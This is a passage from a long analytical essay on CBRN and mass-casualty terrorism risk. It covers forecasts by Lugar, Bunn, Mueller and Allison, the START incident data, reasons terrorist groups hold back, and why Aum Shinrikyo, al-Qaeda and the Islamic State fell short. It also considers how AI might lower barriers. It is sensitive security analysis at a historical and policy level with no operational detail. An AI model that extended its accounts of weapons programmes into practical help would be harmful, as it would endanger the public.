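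The sample was not neutral either. Lugar had co-written the law behind the main American programme for securing ex-Soviet weapons, and he and his staff picked the experts. Of the 84 who answered a question about their own country's spending on non-proliferation, 66 said it was too low and none said it was too high. Lugar said the survey was not a scientific poll, but Booker and colleagues found that most people who cited it ignored this warning.

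The survey also asked how many more countries would acquire nuclear weapons, which is easier to check. The median respondent expected two within five years and four within ten. Only North Korea acquired them, and it had already claimed to have them before Lugar published the survey. Respondents therefore overestimated proliferation by states, which makes it more plausible that they overestimated the risk of terrorism too.

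In December 2008, a commission created by Congress and led by former senators Bob Graham and Jim Talent forecast that, unless the world acted decisively and with great urgency, terrorists would more likely than not use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere by the end of 2013 (restated in WMD Commission, 2010). It expected a biological weapon rather than a nuclear one. According to the Arms Control Association's *WMD Commission Issues Findings*, the forecast drew more attention and criticism than the commission's 15 recommendations.

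No mass-casualty attack with such a weapon followed, but whether the forecast failed depends on its wording. In *Statement of Senator Bob Graham*, Graham told the Senate that the forecast covered nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological weapons, and he set no minimum number of deaths. In April 2013 a man in Mississippi posted letters containing the poison ricin to President Barack Obama and others. Nobody died, and the commission surely had something far worse in mind, but someone reading the forecast literally could say the letters fulfilled it. Laqueur's prediction has the same weakness. Some groups later used chemical weapons in Iraq and Syria, though they killed relatively few people with them.

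The commission could also defend its forecast by pointing to the word "unless" and saying that governments had listened. But in January 2010 it gave the United States an F for its ability to respond quickly to a biological attack. By the commission's own account, the government had not by then done what the commission asked in the area that worried it most.

### Bunn against Mueller

The widest disagreement concerned nuclear terrorism. Bunn (2006), in *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism*, broke the problem into steps: how many groups are serious about it, how often each one tries to get a weapon or material, and how likely an attempt is to end in an explosion. As one plausible example he assumed two groups, each with a 30% chance of making an attempt in any year. That gives 0.6 attempts a year. He gave each attempt a 5.6% chance of ending in an attack, so the annual risk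 is about 3.4%, and over ten years

1 − (1 − 0.034)¹⁰ ≈ 0.29, or 29%.

Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security specialist at Harvard, pointed out that this matched the average in Lugar's survey by coincidence. He also showed that the figure was sensitive to its assumptions. Halving both the probability of acquiring the material and the probability of making a working weapon from it reduces the ten-year risk to 8%. Bunn wrote that the known cases implied an attempt rate of only 10% to 20% a year for each group, and that the 30% in his model assumed many undetected attempts. With the lower rates and everything else unchanged, the model gives a ten-year risk of between 11% and 21%.

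Mueller (2009), in *Atomic Obsession*, argued that nuclear weapons are out of reach for terrorists. He counted twenty obstacles between a group and a successful attack. With a fifty-fifty chance at each, the group would succeed about once in a million attempts, and with a one in three chance at each, about once in 3.5 billion. The security scholar Michael Levi made a similar calculation with ten obstacles and an 80% chance at each, which gives about one in ten. The method can produce almost any answer, depending on the number of obstacles and the odds assigned to each. It also assumes that the obstacles are independent, although a group able to overcome the hardest ones would probably overcome many of the others.

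Downes and Hobbs (2017) found in *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk* that published estimates of the probability of nuclear terrorism differed by up to nine orders of magnitude. They compared Mueller's estimate of one in three billion with that of Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist, who judged an attack "more likely than not". They described both as annual probabilities, but Allison's covered a decade and Mueller's apparently covered a single attempt. If Mueller's odds apply to each of the six attempts per decade in Bunn's example, Allison's estimate is still about 300 million times higher.

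Downes and Hobbs concluded that nuclear terrorism is a "virtual risk", meaning that there is so little relevant data that any numerical estimate is misleading. They recommended using models to find out where experts disagree, and Bunn's model is quite good for that. It shows that Bunn and Mueller disagree about both how often groups try and how often they would succeed, and evidence on one question does little to settle the other.

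Bunn thought the exact probability mattered less for policy. He put the cost of an attack at $4 trillion, so even a 1% risk over ten years would mean an expected loss of $4 billion a year, enough to justify spending a lot on guarding nuclear material. Mueller's reply, in effect, is that alarm can lead to wars, as it did in Iraq, as well as to better security, and no calculation of the expected loss from terrorism includes the cost of those wars.

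### What a missed forecast can prove

Allison was unusually willing to make forecasts that could be proved wrong. In 1995 he warned of nuclear terrorism against American targets before the end of the decade unless the government acted. In 2004 he gave better than even odds of an attack within ten years, and bet colleagues $51 against their $49. In *Nuclear Terrorism*, Allison (2018) admitted losing the bets but stood by the estimate. He argued that if a coin has a 51% chance of landing heads, one toss that lands tails proves very little. He then gave odds of 51% or more for an attack by the end of 2024, but none occurred.

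His point about the coin is correct as far as it goes. The table gives the chance of seeing no attack at all under four different estimates of the risk per decade:

| Chance of an attack per decade | No attack in one decade | No attack in two decades | No attack in five decades |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 51% (Allison) | 49% | 24% | 3% |
| 29% (Bunn's example) | 71% | 50% | 18% |
| 8% (Bunn's lower case) | 92% | 85% | 66% |
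| 1% | 99% | 98% | 95% |

Two decades without an attack are evidence against Allison's estimate, but they don't refute it. Someone who in 2004 thought Allison's 51% and a much lower figure of 1% were equally likely to be true should have favoured 1% by about four to one by the end of 2024. The same twenty years favour 1% over Bunn's 29% by only two to one, and they provide almost no evidence for choosing between 1% and one in a million. Sceptics who treat the absence of attacks as proof that the risk was negligible are therefore claiming too much.

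Broader forecasts are easier to test because they have more chances to come true. If an attack of any of Lugar's four types had a 50% chance of happening in each five-year period, the chance of four such periods passing without one would be only 6%. The absence of an attack over that time is fairly strong evidence that 50% was too high, or became too high as conditions changed.

Conditions did change. Allison stresses that since 2001 the United States and its allies have killed or captured most of al-Qaeda's leaders, and that governments have removed all weapons-usable nuclear material from more than a dozen countries. Perhaps the warnings were right and people acted on them. The record cannot show how much these measures achieved, because nobody can rerun the period without them. But if a forecaster counts an attack as confirmation and the absence of one as successful prevention, no outcome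 could contradict the forecast.

### Bergen on AI

In September 2026 Peter Bergen, a journalist and terrorism analyst at the think tank New America, described the fears that followed 2001 as hype. Terrorists had made only crude weapons that killed few people, which he attributed to the high barriers to making anything better. But he thinks AI and synthetic biology may lower those barriers, and that terrorists will probably be able to create pathogens in ways earlier militants could not.

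This is consistent, because the quiet decades are evidence about the risk under the old conditions, and the old rate no longer applies if AI removes a barrier that used to stop people. Bergen therefore has to show that something important has changed, and some of his reasons are much stronger than others.

He points out that terrorists are often well educated. He and a colleague studied 79 jihadists behind five major attacks between 1993 and 2005. They found that more than half had been to university, and that most of the graduates whose subject was known had studied something scientific or technical. But these attacks fell in the period he calls hype, when education did not get such people past the barriers. Education therefore cannot explain why the present is different, unless AI supplies whatever they lacked.

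Bergen also gives weight to the fact that the AI warnings come from the heads of AI companies rather than politicians, which makes them feel less like politicised hype to him. But some of the earlier warnings came from academics, such as Allison and Bunn, and from the physicist Richard Garwin, who put the chance of a nuclear explosion in an American or European city, by terrorism or other means, at 87% over ten years. AI executives know a lot about what their systems can do but have no special knowledge of terrorists. Their interests are also mixed, since a warning can advertise a powerful product as well as invite regulation.

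Bergen's best argument is about the technology itself. In August 2026, for example, Stanford scientists announced that they had made 16 new viruses designed by an AI program, none of them dangerous to people. One of Lugar's respondents made a similar argument in 2005, writing that "biological advances will make it too easy for terrorists to create weapons". That was a guess, but Bergen's claim is at least easier to check, because researchers can now test how much AI systems help people. He accepts that making viruses this way is still highly complex and needs special laboratories, which would mean that AI has so far added more to knowledge than to access.

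His case is weakest on intent. He infers from the record that terrorists could not use such weapons, but some of his own examples suggest that most had little reason to try. A gunman with no training from any terrorist group killed 49 people in an Orlando nightclub in 2016, about ten times as many as Ivins. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, which Bergen cites, says that guns, bombs and vehicles remain attractive to terrorists because they work. It also warns that terrorists are good at adopting existing technology, so they might take up a new method once others had made it easy and reliable.

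The comparison with Ivins also offers limited reassurance. If Bale and Ackerman were right that the sender did not want massive casualties, the small death toll is little evidence of what someone with the same training and access who wanted to kill more people could have done.

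## Why have few terrorist groups sought mass-casualty weapons?

Most terrorist groups have never tried to get a weapon that could kill thousands of people. Some may have lacked the means, and others may not have wanted one, but the record of attacks would look much the same in either case. The difference matters for forecasts about AI, because AI that supplies the means will change little if most groups never wanted such a weapon.

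In *Framework for Analyzing the Future Threat of WMD Terrorism* (2012), the terrorism scholar James Forest divides the explanations into practical constraints, such as a lack of skill, money or materials, and strategic constraints, which are reasons not to want the weapon at all. He argues that practical constraints cannot be the whole explanation, because attacks did not rise meaningfully even as private firms around the world produced more and more of the relevant materials and technology. This is suggestive, but something other than access to those materials and technology may have been stopping groups.

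### What the incident records show

The main dataset is Profiles of Incidents involving CBRN and Non-State Actors (POICN), from START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland. *Pick Your POICN* (Binder and Ackerman, 2019) introduced the dataset, which then covered 517 ideologically motivated events from 1990 to 2017.

Ackerman, Binder and Iarocci (2014), in *A Global Picture of Non-State Actors and CBRN*, sort events into three levels. "Plot/pursuit" covers everything from a group discussing the possibility to a failed attempt to acquire an agent. "Possession" means that the group obtained an agent but did not use it. Any use counts as an attack. Of the 88 American events up to 2013, 35 were plots or pursuits, 6 were cases of possession and 47 were attacks.

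The coders also use two finer labels, which the National Academies' *Chemical Terrorism* (2024) explains. A "protoplot" is a sign of interest without a defined plan, such as hiring a weapons scientist. "Heightened interest" marks the more serious events, but five casualties are enough to qualify, far fewer than a mass-casualty attack would cause.

*Breaking taboos*, an article on why insurgents pursue these weapons, reports that 224 of the 517 events involved the use of an agent. The successor database, described in Binder (2025), *Global Chemical, Biological, Radiological, & Nuclear Data Suite & Portal*, runs to 2024 and has 593 events, including 284 attacks or attempted attacks. That share, nearly half, probably overstates how often people who take an interest go on to attack, because attacks tend to get into the newspapers, while conversations that led nowhere usually leave no trace.

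| Ideology | All events | Attacks or attempted attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Islamist | 199 | 70 |
| Ethnonationalist | 126 | 56 |
| Cult | 44 | 27 |
| Left-wing | 41 | 28 |
| Right-wing | 22 | 2 |
| Anti-abortion | 22 | 22 |
| Animal rights or environmental | 13 | 10 |
| Possibly criminal | 43 | 12 |
| Other | 23 | 12 |
| Unknown | 60 | 45 |
| Total | 593 | 284 |

Islamists lead the table, but it does not give the number of groups of each kind, so it cannot show whether a typical Islamist group is more interested in mass-casualty weapons than other groups are. Religious groups of all faiths were also becoming more common, rising from 2 of 64 known terrorist groups in 1980 to 25 of 58 in 1995, according to a count cited by the Congressional Research Service.

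Of the 284 attacks, Binder knows of only 65 in which the agent itself killed anyone. The known deaths total 546 over 35 years, fewer than a fifth of the toll on 11 September 2001. The true figure is probably higher, because public information on deaths is missing for 28 attacks. Only 28 of the 284 attacks involved a biological agent, and since 2011 every biological attack has used a toxin, a poison that cannot spread from person to person.

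The number of terrorist groups that have sought mass-casualty weapons depends on what one counts. Forest wrote that of hundreds of terrorist groups in the past century, only a handful had used or tried to use any weapon of mass destruction. The National Academies' figures, drawn from POICN, show 78 named organisations with at least an interest in chemical weapons between 1990 and 2020, and 28 that used them. These counts differ partly because they use different definitions. Ackerman and Jacome wrote for NDU Press (2018) that not every CBRN weapon is a weapon of mass destruction, and that groups short of resources are far more likely to plan something small. Very few of the groups interested in chemical weapons seem to have made a serious effort to kill thousands with them.

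The number of events has mostly fallen since about 2000, and 2017 was the last year with more than ten. Aum Shinrikyo, al-Qaeda in Iraq and the Islamic State account for the three main surges in attacks. Technical information became much easier to find online over the same period, so more information did not by itself lead to more recorded attempts. But policing also intensified, which may have hidden an effect of easier access to information.

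### What the records miss

START works only from public sources, and these are uneven. Of the 541 individuals in a companion database, 187 were active in the United States. Binder attributes this mainly to the openness of American courts. Of 24 events in China, 22 date from 1998, when the government blamed them all on a single group. Ackerman and Pinson (2022) acknowledge in *Speaking Truth to Sources* that many reported incidents are controversial. They developed a way to rate their confidence that each one happened as described.

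When the police stop a plot early, nobody can tell how far the plotters would have got, and the authorities rarely explain how they discovered the plot. According to START, Binder told a conference that the public record probably understates the role of electronic surveillance by a wide margin, because many searches that look like ordinary police work likely began with an intercepted message.

The worst gap for explaining restraint is that a group that considers such a weapon and rejects it may leave no record. The database contains only actors who showed some interest, so researchers cannot use it alone to compare them with groups that showed none. They can use it to refute the claim that a certain kind of group never shows interest in these weapons, but not to measure how often a particular reason leads groups to hold back.

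### Reasons to hold back

A group that relies on a population for money, recruits and hiding places has reason to avoid an attack that would disgust its supporters. Forest argues that such a group could lose all three if people came to see its members as deranged murderers. CSIS adds that a large biological attack might also harm the supporters, which even the Islamic State would not want. The argument about harm to supporters is most convincing for a contagious disease, because attackers cannot keep it from spreading to their own side.

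The argument that dependence on supporters restrains terrorist groups is less convincing for chemical weapons. Forest gives the example of the FARC, Marxist rebels in Colombia who hoped to govern the country and so needed to leave its people and territory relatively undamaged. But POICN lists nine chemical incidents involving the FARC, including six uses. The National Academies conclude that having a constituency does not by itself stop a group from choosing chemical weapons, since many ethnonationalist groups with constituencies have pursued them. Restraint seems to depend on whether supporters would object. They may not mind much if the victims are enemy soldiers or live far away, and Forest suggests that such distance could have weakened restraint among Tamil and Chechen separatists. Dependence on supporters therefore probably limits the scale of an attack and the choice of victims more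 than it prevents the use of chemical weapons.

Some attackers have no supporters to lose. CSIS worries most about cults and about the people whom the FBI calls "nihilistic violent extremists", who hate society in general and want it to collapse. People with private motives also have no supporters to lose. Binder's companion database includes 12 individuals who each killed five or more people with CBRN agents, for a total of 203 deaths. All 12 were criminals with no ideological cause.

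Fear of retaliation should most deter established groups with leaders, territory and allies. Forest thinks it restrains Hezbollah from using such weapons against Israel and Chechen groups from using them against Russia. He infers this largely from the groups' circumstances and leaders' general instinct to survive. The Chechen case is doubtful, because POICN attributes 28 chemical incidents to Chechen rebels, including seven uses. The rebels may still have kept their attacks small for fear of the Russian response, but the data cannot show this.

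The aftermath of 11 September 2001 supports the argument and also shows its weakness. Al-Qaeda lost its sanctuary in Afghanistan and many of its leaders, which should discourage other groups. But retaliation deters only those who expect it, and the prospect did not stop bin Laden. According to research that Forest cites, he overestimated the chance that the attacks would force American concessions.

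Deterrence also requires a known culprit with something to lose. Whoever posted the anthrax letters stayed hidden for years, and a suicide attacker does not expect to be punished. Rebels in a civil war are already fighting the state that would retaliate. Binder found that at least 122 of the 284 attacks took place amid an active insurgency. Fear of a stronger enemy can even make such weapons attractive. In November 2001, bin Laden told a journalist that al-Qaeda had chemical and nuclear weapons "as deterrent", Peter Bergen recalls in CTC Sentinel (2026). The claim was a boast, but it shows that deterrence can be a motive.

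Moral and religious doctrine can discourage a group from using mass-casualty weapons or justify their use. In 1998, Bin Laden called acquiring weapons of mass destruction a religious duty. In May 2003, a militant Saudi cleric, Nasir al-Fahd, issued a fatwa that permitted their use against large numbers of American civilians. He would have had little reason to issue it if everyone in the movement had already thought such attacks permissible.

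The evidence is mixed on whether religious groups are the most willing to seek mass-casualty weapons, as Hoffman and others expected. The National Academies report that quantitative studies disagree about whether religious ideology and cult-like leadership matter, although both feature prominently in the chemical attacks with the most casualties. Forest saw too little interest among groups of any category to establish a link. He also notes that religious sects have used such weapons for worldly reasons. In 1984, followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh contaminated restaurant food in Oregon to try to influence a local election.

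A movement's typical beliefs are a poor guide to its most extreme members. Kallenborn argues that most radical environmentalists reject violence, but that a fringe wants to kill on a large scale and is held back mainly by a lack of capability. The movement also attracts more capable people than most movements do, which makes an exception more likely.

A failed experiment wastes a group's money and time, and tests and purchases may lead the police to the whole network. A new weapon may also injure the people who handle it. The Congressional Research Service doubts that volunteers willing to die instantly in an explosion would as readily accept a slow death from disease or poison.

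Binder's database provides some direct evidence for this cause of restraint. It includes 32 plots that the plotters themselves abandoned, at least 12 of which led to a plot with conventional weapons. In 2017 an Islamic State cell in Sydney dropped its plan for a chemical attack, tried and failed to put a bomb on an aircraft, then returned to the chemical plan before the police intervened. The cell cared more about carrying out an attack than about which weapon it used. Failure does less harm to a rich group that controls territory, as the Islamic State did, and a lone actor has no organisation to endanger.

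Finally, familiar weapons are effective. CSIS reports that guns and several types of bomb accounted for more than 80% of terrorist attacks in the last decade. On New Year's Day 2025, a man with a truck killed 14 people in New Orleans, more than have died in most chemical attacks on record. A harder method offers little to someone who wants publicity, revenge or a few dozen deaths, even if AI made it somewhat easier. But an apocalyptic cult that wants to kill millions cannot do so with familiar weapons, so this reason is weakest for the people who most want mass casualties.

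Forest judged that most of the groups that worried American officials faced both strong practical and strong strategic constraints, and in 2012 he knew of none that was largely free of both. If AI weakened only the practical constraints, most of these groups would still have strategic reasons not to seek mass-casualty weapons. The exceptions would be actors who already want such a weapon and lack only the skill. Forest counted al-Qaeda among the groups with few strategic constraints.

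### Slow to invent, quick to copy

Two 2026 publications use the history of terrorists' use of technology to argue against alarm about AI. In one, a CSIS brief, Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian describe terrorist groups as conservative organisations that work with little money under constant pressure. Few of their members are scientists or engineers, and secrecy makes it hard to experiment or seek help.

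Andrew Glazzard, David McIlhatton and Paul Martin take a similar view in the Combating Terrorism Center's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*. They ask three questions about any technology: what it can do, how easily a terrorist can get and use it, and what effect it has on the world and on an audience. They drew these from two earlier checklists, which they admit are untested. They write that terrorists have been early adopters of communications technology, from nineteenth-century newspapers to social media, but for attacks use whatever is cheap, easy and close at hand. Terrorists can be inventive with such things, as when the Provisional IRA repurposed a pocket timer made to remind motorists about parking meters.

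The best evidence Glazzard and his colleagues offer is that nobody can yet confidently attribute a single destructive cyber-attack to a terrorist organisation, even though computers are cheap and widely available. In 2009 President Obama warned that al-Qaeda and other groups had spoken of their desire to attack the United States by computer. Terrorists in those years relied on knives and vehicles, and the new technology that mattered most to them was live streaming.

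Terrorist groups are cautious about new technology, but they do adopt it. Byman and Subrahmanian acknowledge that the Islamic State used social media more effectively than most governments and that Hezbollah has made drones part of its operations. Both groups waited until others had made the technology work. If terrorists avoid a weapon because it is expensive and unreliable, their restraint lasts only as long as the weapon stays expensive and unreliable. That restraint could also end abruptly. The Congressional Research Service notes that groups tend to imitate past successes, and Forest suggests that one group's success with a CBRN weapon could prompt its rivals to follow.

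This reply is correct, but people can easily apply it to the wrong technology. Chatbots are already cheap, and terrorists have begun to use them. But chatbots don't make a biological weapon cheap or reliable, because an attacker would still need materials, facilities and practical skill. A tactically conservative group would change its mind only if the whole weapons project became dependable enough to compete with a truck attack.

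Both publications are also mainly about organisations. Groups are cautious partly because they have members to protect and a reputation to lose. An isolated person has neither, and may care more about making an impression than about using a reliable weapon.

### Al-Zawahiri's letter

Intent may also depend partly on what people believe they can do. The best-known evidence is a 1999 memo from al-Zawahiri to Mohammed Atef, al-Qaeda's military commander, which journalists found on a computer in Afghanistan after the fall of the Taliban. Al-Zawahiri wrote that his enemies had drawn the group's attention to these weapons by talking about how easy they were to make.

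The letter is weaker evidence than its frequent quotation suggests. Bin Laden had reportedly sought such weapons since the early 1990s, so Western alarm in the late 1990s cannot have started the group's interest. Al-Zawahiri may also have cited the enemy's fear of the weapons to win the support of the colleague he was writing to. At most, the letter shows that public warnings gave one senior leader an argument for pursuing them.

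Warnings about mass-casualty weapons usually claim that the weapons are terrible and that they are easy to make. The first claim may give a group a reason to want them. The second affects intent by changing how capable a group thinks it is, since a leader who expects to fail has little reason to begin. According to al-Zawahiri, the claim that mattered to al-Qaeda was that the weapons are easy to make.

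Monterey Institute figures reproduced by the Congressional Research Service show that hoaxes rose from 25 in 2000 to 603 in 2001, the year of the anthrax letters, while actual chemical and biological incidents fell from 48 to 25. The enormous publicity apparently inspired hundreds of hoaxes but very few real attacks. A single year is weak evidence, however, especially as the letters came in the autumn and a serious imitator would have needed longer to prepare.

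Public warnings about AI often make the same two claims. The Congressional Research Service cautioned in 2003 that hyping the threat could add to terrorists' incentives. Binder and Ackerman (2023), who think the threat might grow, likewise say in *CBRN Terrorism* that authorities must not exaggerate or amplify it. But governments cannot easily justify restrictions on AI models without saying what they fear. The Congressional Research Service also thought that preparing the public makes an attack less attractive, because part of the attack's purpose is to cause panic. Officials can explain the possible harm and the need for safeguards without telling everyone that the task has become easy. If the evidence shows that it is still hard, saying so may even discourage people from trying.

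The comparison with 1999 is limited because al-Zawahiri had to rely on his enemies' statements about how easy the weapons were to make, whereas anyone can now ask a chatbot. Another speech by an official or executive therefore probably adds little. The way a chatbot answers may matter more, since fluency and confidence can persuade beginners that they understand a task they could not carry out. Glazzard and his colleagues use the term "false affordance" for a tool that seems to offer a use it does not have.

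Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, expect AI-assisted planning to increase the number of terrorist attempts by enlarging the pool of capable people, though they do not estimate by how much. False confidence could also increase attempts without making anyone more capable. Most of the extra attempts would fail, and some might even save lives if the plotters would otherwise have used conventional weapons and been more likely to succeed. Binder observes that a government could conceivably prefer not to discourage a CBRN plot for this reason. Relying on plots to fail would be dangerous, because people who keep trying may learn from their failures and the AI systems that help them are improving.

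## Why did the groups that tried fall short?

Aum Shinrikyo, al-Qaeda and the Islamic State all wanted unconventional weapons, and each had far more money, people or territory than an ordinary terrorist group. None killed thousands of people with such a weapon. Their intent is much better documented than most groups', so their attempts are the best available evidence about capability and access.

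### Three organisations

Aum Shinrikyo was an apocalyptic sect whose leader, Shoko Asahara, was prepared to cause mass deaths. Bergen writes in CTC Sentinel that it had tens of thousands of followers, took hundreds of millions of dollars from them in donations, and deliberately recruited some of Japan's most talented people. But by most estimates more of the followers lived in Russia than in Japan, and only a small inner circle worked on weapons. Aum controlled no territory beyond its own compounds, but the Japanese police were slow to investigate a registered religious organisation, so it had years to work with little interference.

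Aum Shinrikyo's attack on the Tokyo subway killed 13 people and injured more than 5,500, according to Zanders in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*. Its attack in Matsumoto nine months earlier had killed eight. Aum also ran the most extensive biological programme by any non-state group yet discovered, according to Bleek in *CNS Issue Brief*. As far as anyone knows, the programme killed nobody.

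Much of what outsiders know about that programme comes from a study by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, led the project, which lasted several years (CNAS, 2011). His team interviewed key members of the sect, some of them on death row (NTI, *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*).

The researchers Marshall and Juelich drew on this work for an article in War on the Rocks on 20 November 2026, which Vladimir Ovchinsky (2026) summarises for Russian readers in *ИИ и биотерроризм* ("AI and Bioterrorism"). They attribute much of Aum's failure to the way it worked. Secrecy cut members off from colleagues who had relevant expertise. The hierarchy left technical decisions to people who did not know enough to make them. Internal rivalry encouraged members to push their projects forward without reliable checks. The head of the biological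 programme had not finished his postgraduate studies, and he gave important tasks to members with no training in biology. Asahara was also impatient. He once refused a delay of about two months and ordered his followers to improvise.

Al-Qaeda wanted to force the United States out of the Muslim world. Harmouch reports that in the 1990s the group paid $1.5 million for uranium in Sudan, and that in Afghanistan it built laboratories, trained members in chemical and biological warfare and recruited qualified scientists. American officials believed bin Laden almost certainly had access to a nerve agent.

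Al-Qaeda's purchase of uranium shows that a group can spend heavily without getting closer to a weapon. The 9/11 Commission put the cost of the September 11 attacks, the deadliest terrorist attack in history, at $400,000 to $500,000. Al-Qaeda paid at least three times that for the uranium. Harmouch says a test found the uranium genuine, but genuine uranium may still be useless in a weapon. Bin Laden later claimed to have material for a bomb, but Bergen thinks he was almost certainly lying and had very likely bought radioactive waste.

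Al-Qaeda's dealings with scientists were no more productive. Before September 11, bin Laden met Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood, a nuclear scientist who had lost his post in Pakistan's programme because of his militant views. Mahmood showed him a sketch of a bomb, which Bergen says was a very long way from building one. For biological weapons, al-Qaeda hoped that hiring a specialist would be the quickest, safest and cheapest way to start, and it found a Pakistani microbiologist, Rauf Ahmad. According to Marshall and Juelich, Ahmad complained of lacking resources, staff and time, and was unwilling to do any laboratory work himself. A count of al-Qaeda's scientists would have included him, but the group still had nobody to do that work. It then lost its laboratories and its sanctuary in the American invasion.

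Al-Qaeda's branch in Iraq used chemical bombs from late 2006 to mid-2007. Charles Faddis, who headed the CIA's operations against the bombers, told Bergen that people were dying from the explosions, not the chemical. American forces killed or captured many of those responsible.

That branch became the Islamic State, which wanted to rule its own state and did so for several years. It had some 30,000 fighters, drew about 40,000 recruits from around the Muslim world, and taxed and extorted a population larger than New York City's. It used crude chemical weapons dozens of times against the Iraqi army and Syrian Kurdish forces. A more ambitious effort between 2015 and 2017 still produced chemical weapons inferior to those that armies had used in the First World War.

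The Islamic State's chemical attacks have no agreed death toll, but the 546 known deaths in Binder's database, which covers every group in the world since 1990, suggest a rough upper limit.

| | Aum Shinrikyo | Al-Qaeda | Islamic State |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aim | Bring about or survive an apocalypse | Drive the United States out of the Muslim world | Rule and expand a state |
| Money | Hundreds of millions of dollars in donations | $1.5 million for uranium, but a research budget of a few thousand dollars | Taxes and extortion from millions of people |
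| People | Tens of thousands of followers, some of them scientists | A few recruited specialists | Some 30,000 fighters |
| Territory | Its own compounds in Japan | Sanctuary in Afghanistan until 2001 | Much of Syria and Iraq from 2014 |
| Outcome | 21 deaths in the Tokyo and Matsumoto attacks; none known from biological weapons | No known deaths from CBRN weapons, apart from its Iraqi branch's bombs | Dozens of crude chemical attacks, toll uncertain |
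| Organisational problems | Secrecy, rivalry, unqualified decision-makers | Too few staff, a reluctant specialist, loss of its sanctuary | Constant war |

No single shortage explains all three results. Aum had plenty of money and time, al-Qaeda had a safe place to work, and the Islamic State had money, land and people. So none of these is enough without the others, and the Islamic State's record suggests that even money, land and people together may not be enough for a group at war.

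But the three groups had different aims. The Islamic State used chemical weapons mostly against soldiers, to supplement guns and explosives that killed far more people. It may never have planned to kill thousands with chemical weapons, in which case it fell short partly because doing so was not a priority. Al-Qaeda's small research budget suggests the same about that group. Only Aum spent heavily for years on weapons it hoped would kill on a huge scale, which is why so much of the argument about capability concerns this one sect.

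### What a group needs besides information

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a specialist on weapons proliferation, offers the fullest general explanation of such failures. Her book *Barriers to Bioweapons* examines government programmes, including the Soviet and American ones, as well as Aum's. She argues that building a weapon depends at least as much on people and how they work together as on documents and equipment. The government programmes support her case because they ran into trouble despite having money, legal protection and trained staff. *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, an episode of the podcast Hear This Idea, introduces her as arguing that policymakers still underestimate the difficulty.

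The groups that tried fell short in large part because they lacked tacit knowledge, the skill that people learn by practice and from one another and that written instructions do not fully convey. The philosopher Michael Polanyi, who introduced the idea, described it as knowing more than we can tell. Reading even an excellent book about surgery does not enable someone to operate. Similarly, a group cannot acquire tacit knowledge by collecting documents. Hiring an expert helps only with work that the expert has personally done, and only if the expert is willing to do it again or teach others.

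Teamwork is a separate problem, because a weapons programme involves several disciplines and one person is unlikely to have mastered them all. Specialists have to understand one another's work well enough to notice when a colleague's result will cause trouble for their own. They usually learn this by working side by side for a long time, so a team that breaks up loses some of its skill even if every member is still alive and free.

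Secrecy makes it harder for a group to learn from its mistakes. A scientist whose experiment fails in an ordinary laboratory can ask colleagues there or elsewhere for help, or send a paper to a critical reviewer. A member of an illegal project can do little of this. Leaders keep members apart so that a single arrest will not expose everyone, but members may then not find out that someone else in the group could explain what went wrong. If leaders relaxed the secrecy, members would learn faster, but the police might find them sooner.

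Bad management can make a project fail even when its scientists are good. Leaders decide who runs the project and how long it may take, and they influence whether subordinates dare to report bad news. In a sect whose leader claims supernatural insight, subordinates have a strong incentive to report progress rather than failure. Al-Qaeda's managers made a more ordinary mistake when they took on a specialist but didn't give him the staff and resources he said he needed.

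Police and armies add to these difficulties. They arrest or kill skilled people and destroy the places where they work, and fear of them makes groups hurry. Aum's members improvised partly because they feared discovery, even though the police were not closing in. According to CSIS, failure can be fatal to both individual terrorists and their organisations, so they cannot experiment as freely as university researchers.

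Police have also stopped smaller plots. Bergen describes attempts to make the poison ricin by an al-Qaeda-linked militant in Britain in 2003, an Islamic State supporter in Cologne in 2018 and, in 2025, a doctor in India linked to the Islamic State's Afghan branch. None of them used a weapon. Bergen counts these cases as part of a record of failure and says ricin has nearly always failed as a terrorist weapon. But an arrest ends a plot before anyone can see whether it would have worked, so these cases are better evidence of good policing than of how hard the task was.

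Some biosecurity specialists think their colleagues rely far too much on tacit knowledge as a barrier to attacks. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026), written for SecureBio, an organisation that works to prevent biological attacks, complains that "tacit knowledge" is an umbrella term for any know-how a laboratory experiment might require, and argues that a would-be attacker's inexperience is a weak safeguard. Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and their co-authors have about 60 years of laboratory experience between them.

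The term "tacit knowledge" explains failure too easily. Whenever a group fails, an analyst can say that it must have lacked tacit knowledge, so no failure could count against the theory. A better test would name the skill in advance and measure how long beginners take to acquire it, with or without help from AI. Researchers have begun to run trials of this kind. Tacit knowledge can also be learned. Universities teach laboratory skills to many students every year, so inexperience may only delay a patient person.

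But that criticism applies to only one part of the explanation. Practical skill would not have ended the rivalry inside Aum or given al-Qaeda back its sanctuary. Ouagrham-Gormley's account is strongest where the obstacles reinforce one another. Police pressure leads to more secrecy, secrecy leaves mistakes undiscovered, and a leader who sees no progress demands results sooner, so a group that escapes police pressure may find several of the other obstacles easier to overcome too.

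### Engineers among militants

In Bergen's study of 79 jihadists, everyone who had masterminded one of the attacks had a degree. He also cites *Engineers of Jihad*, a book by sociologist Diego Gambetta and political scientist Steffen Hertog, who looked at the education of 335 militants of several ideologies. Among those who had been to university, engineering was by far the most common subject.

In their earlier work on Islamist radicals, Gambetta and Hertog thought engineers were probably so common because engineering attracts people with a certain cast of mind and because many engineers in Muslim countries had been frustrated by poor career prospects. They found this more plausible than the idea that groups recruited engineers for their skills. If they are right, the number of engineers in a movement is better evidence about where intent comes from than about what the movement can build.

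A degree is also far too broad a measure of expertise. Civil, software and chemical engineers have learned different things, and many graduates never practise what they studied. "Biologist" is just as vague. Marshall and Juelich say that the head of Aum's biological programme probably had general laboratory knowledge and understood the concepts, but had no deep training in the work he had taken on. They conclude that expertise is not something a group either has or lacks. The same objection applies to threat assessments that award points for every scientist on a membership list.

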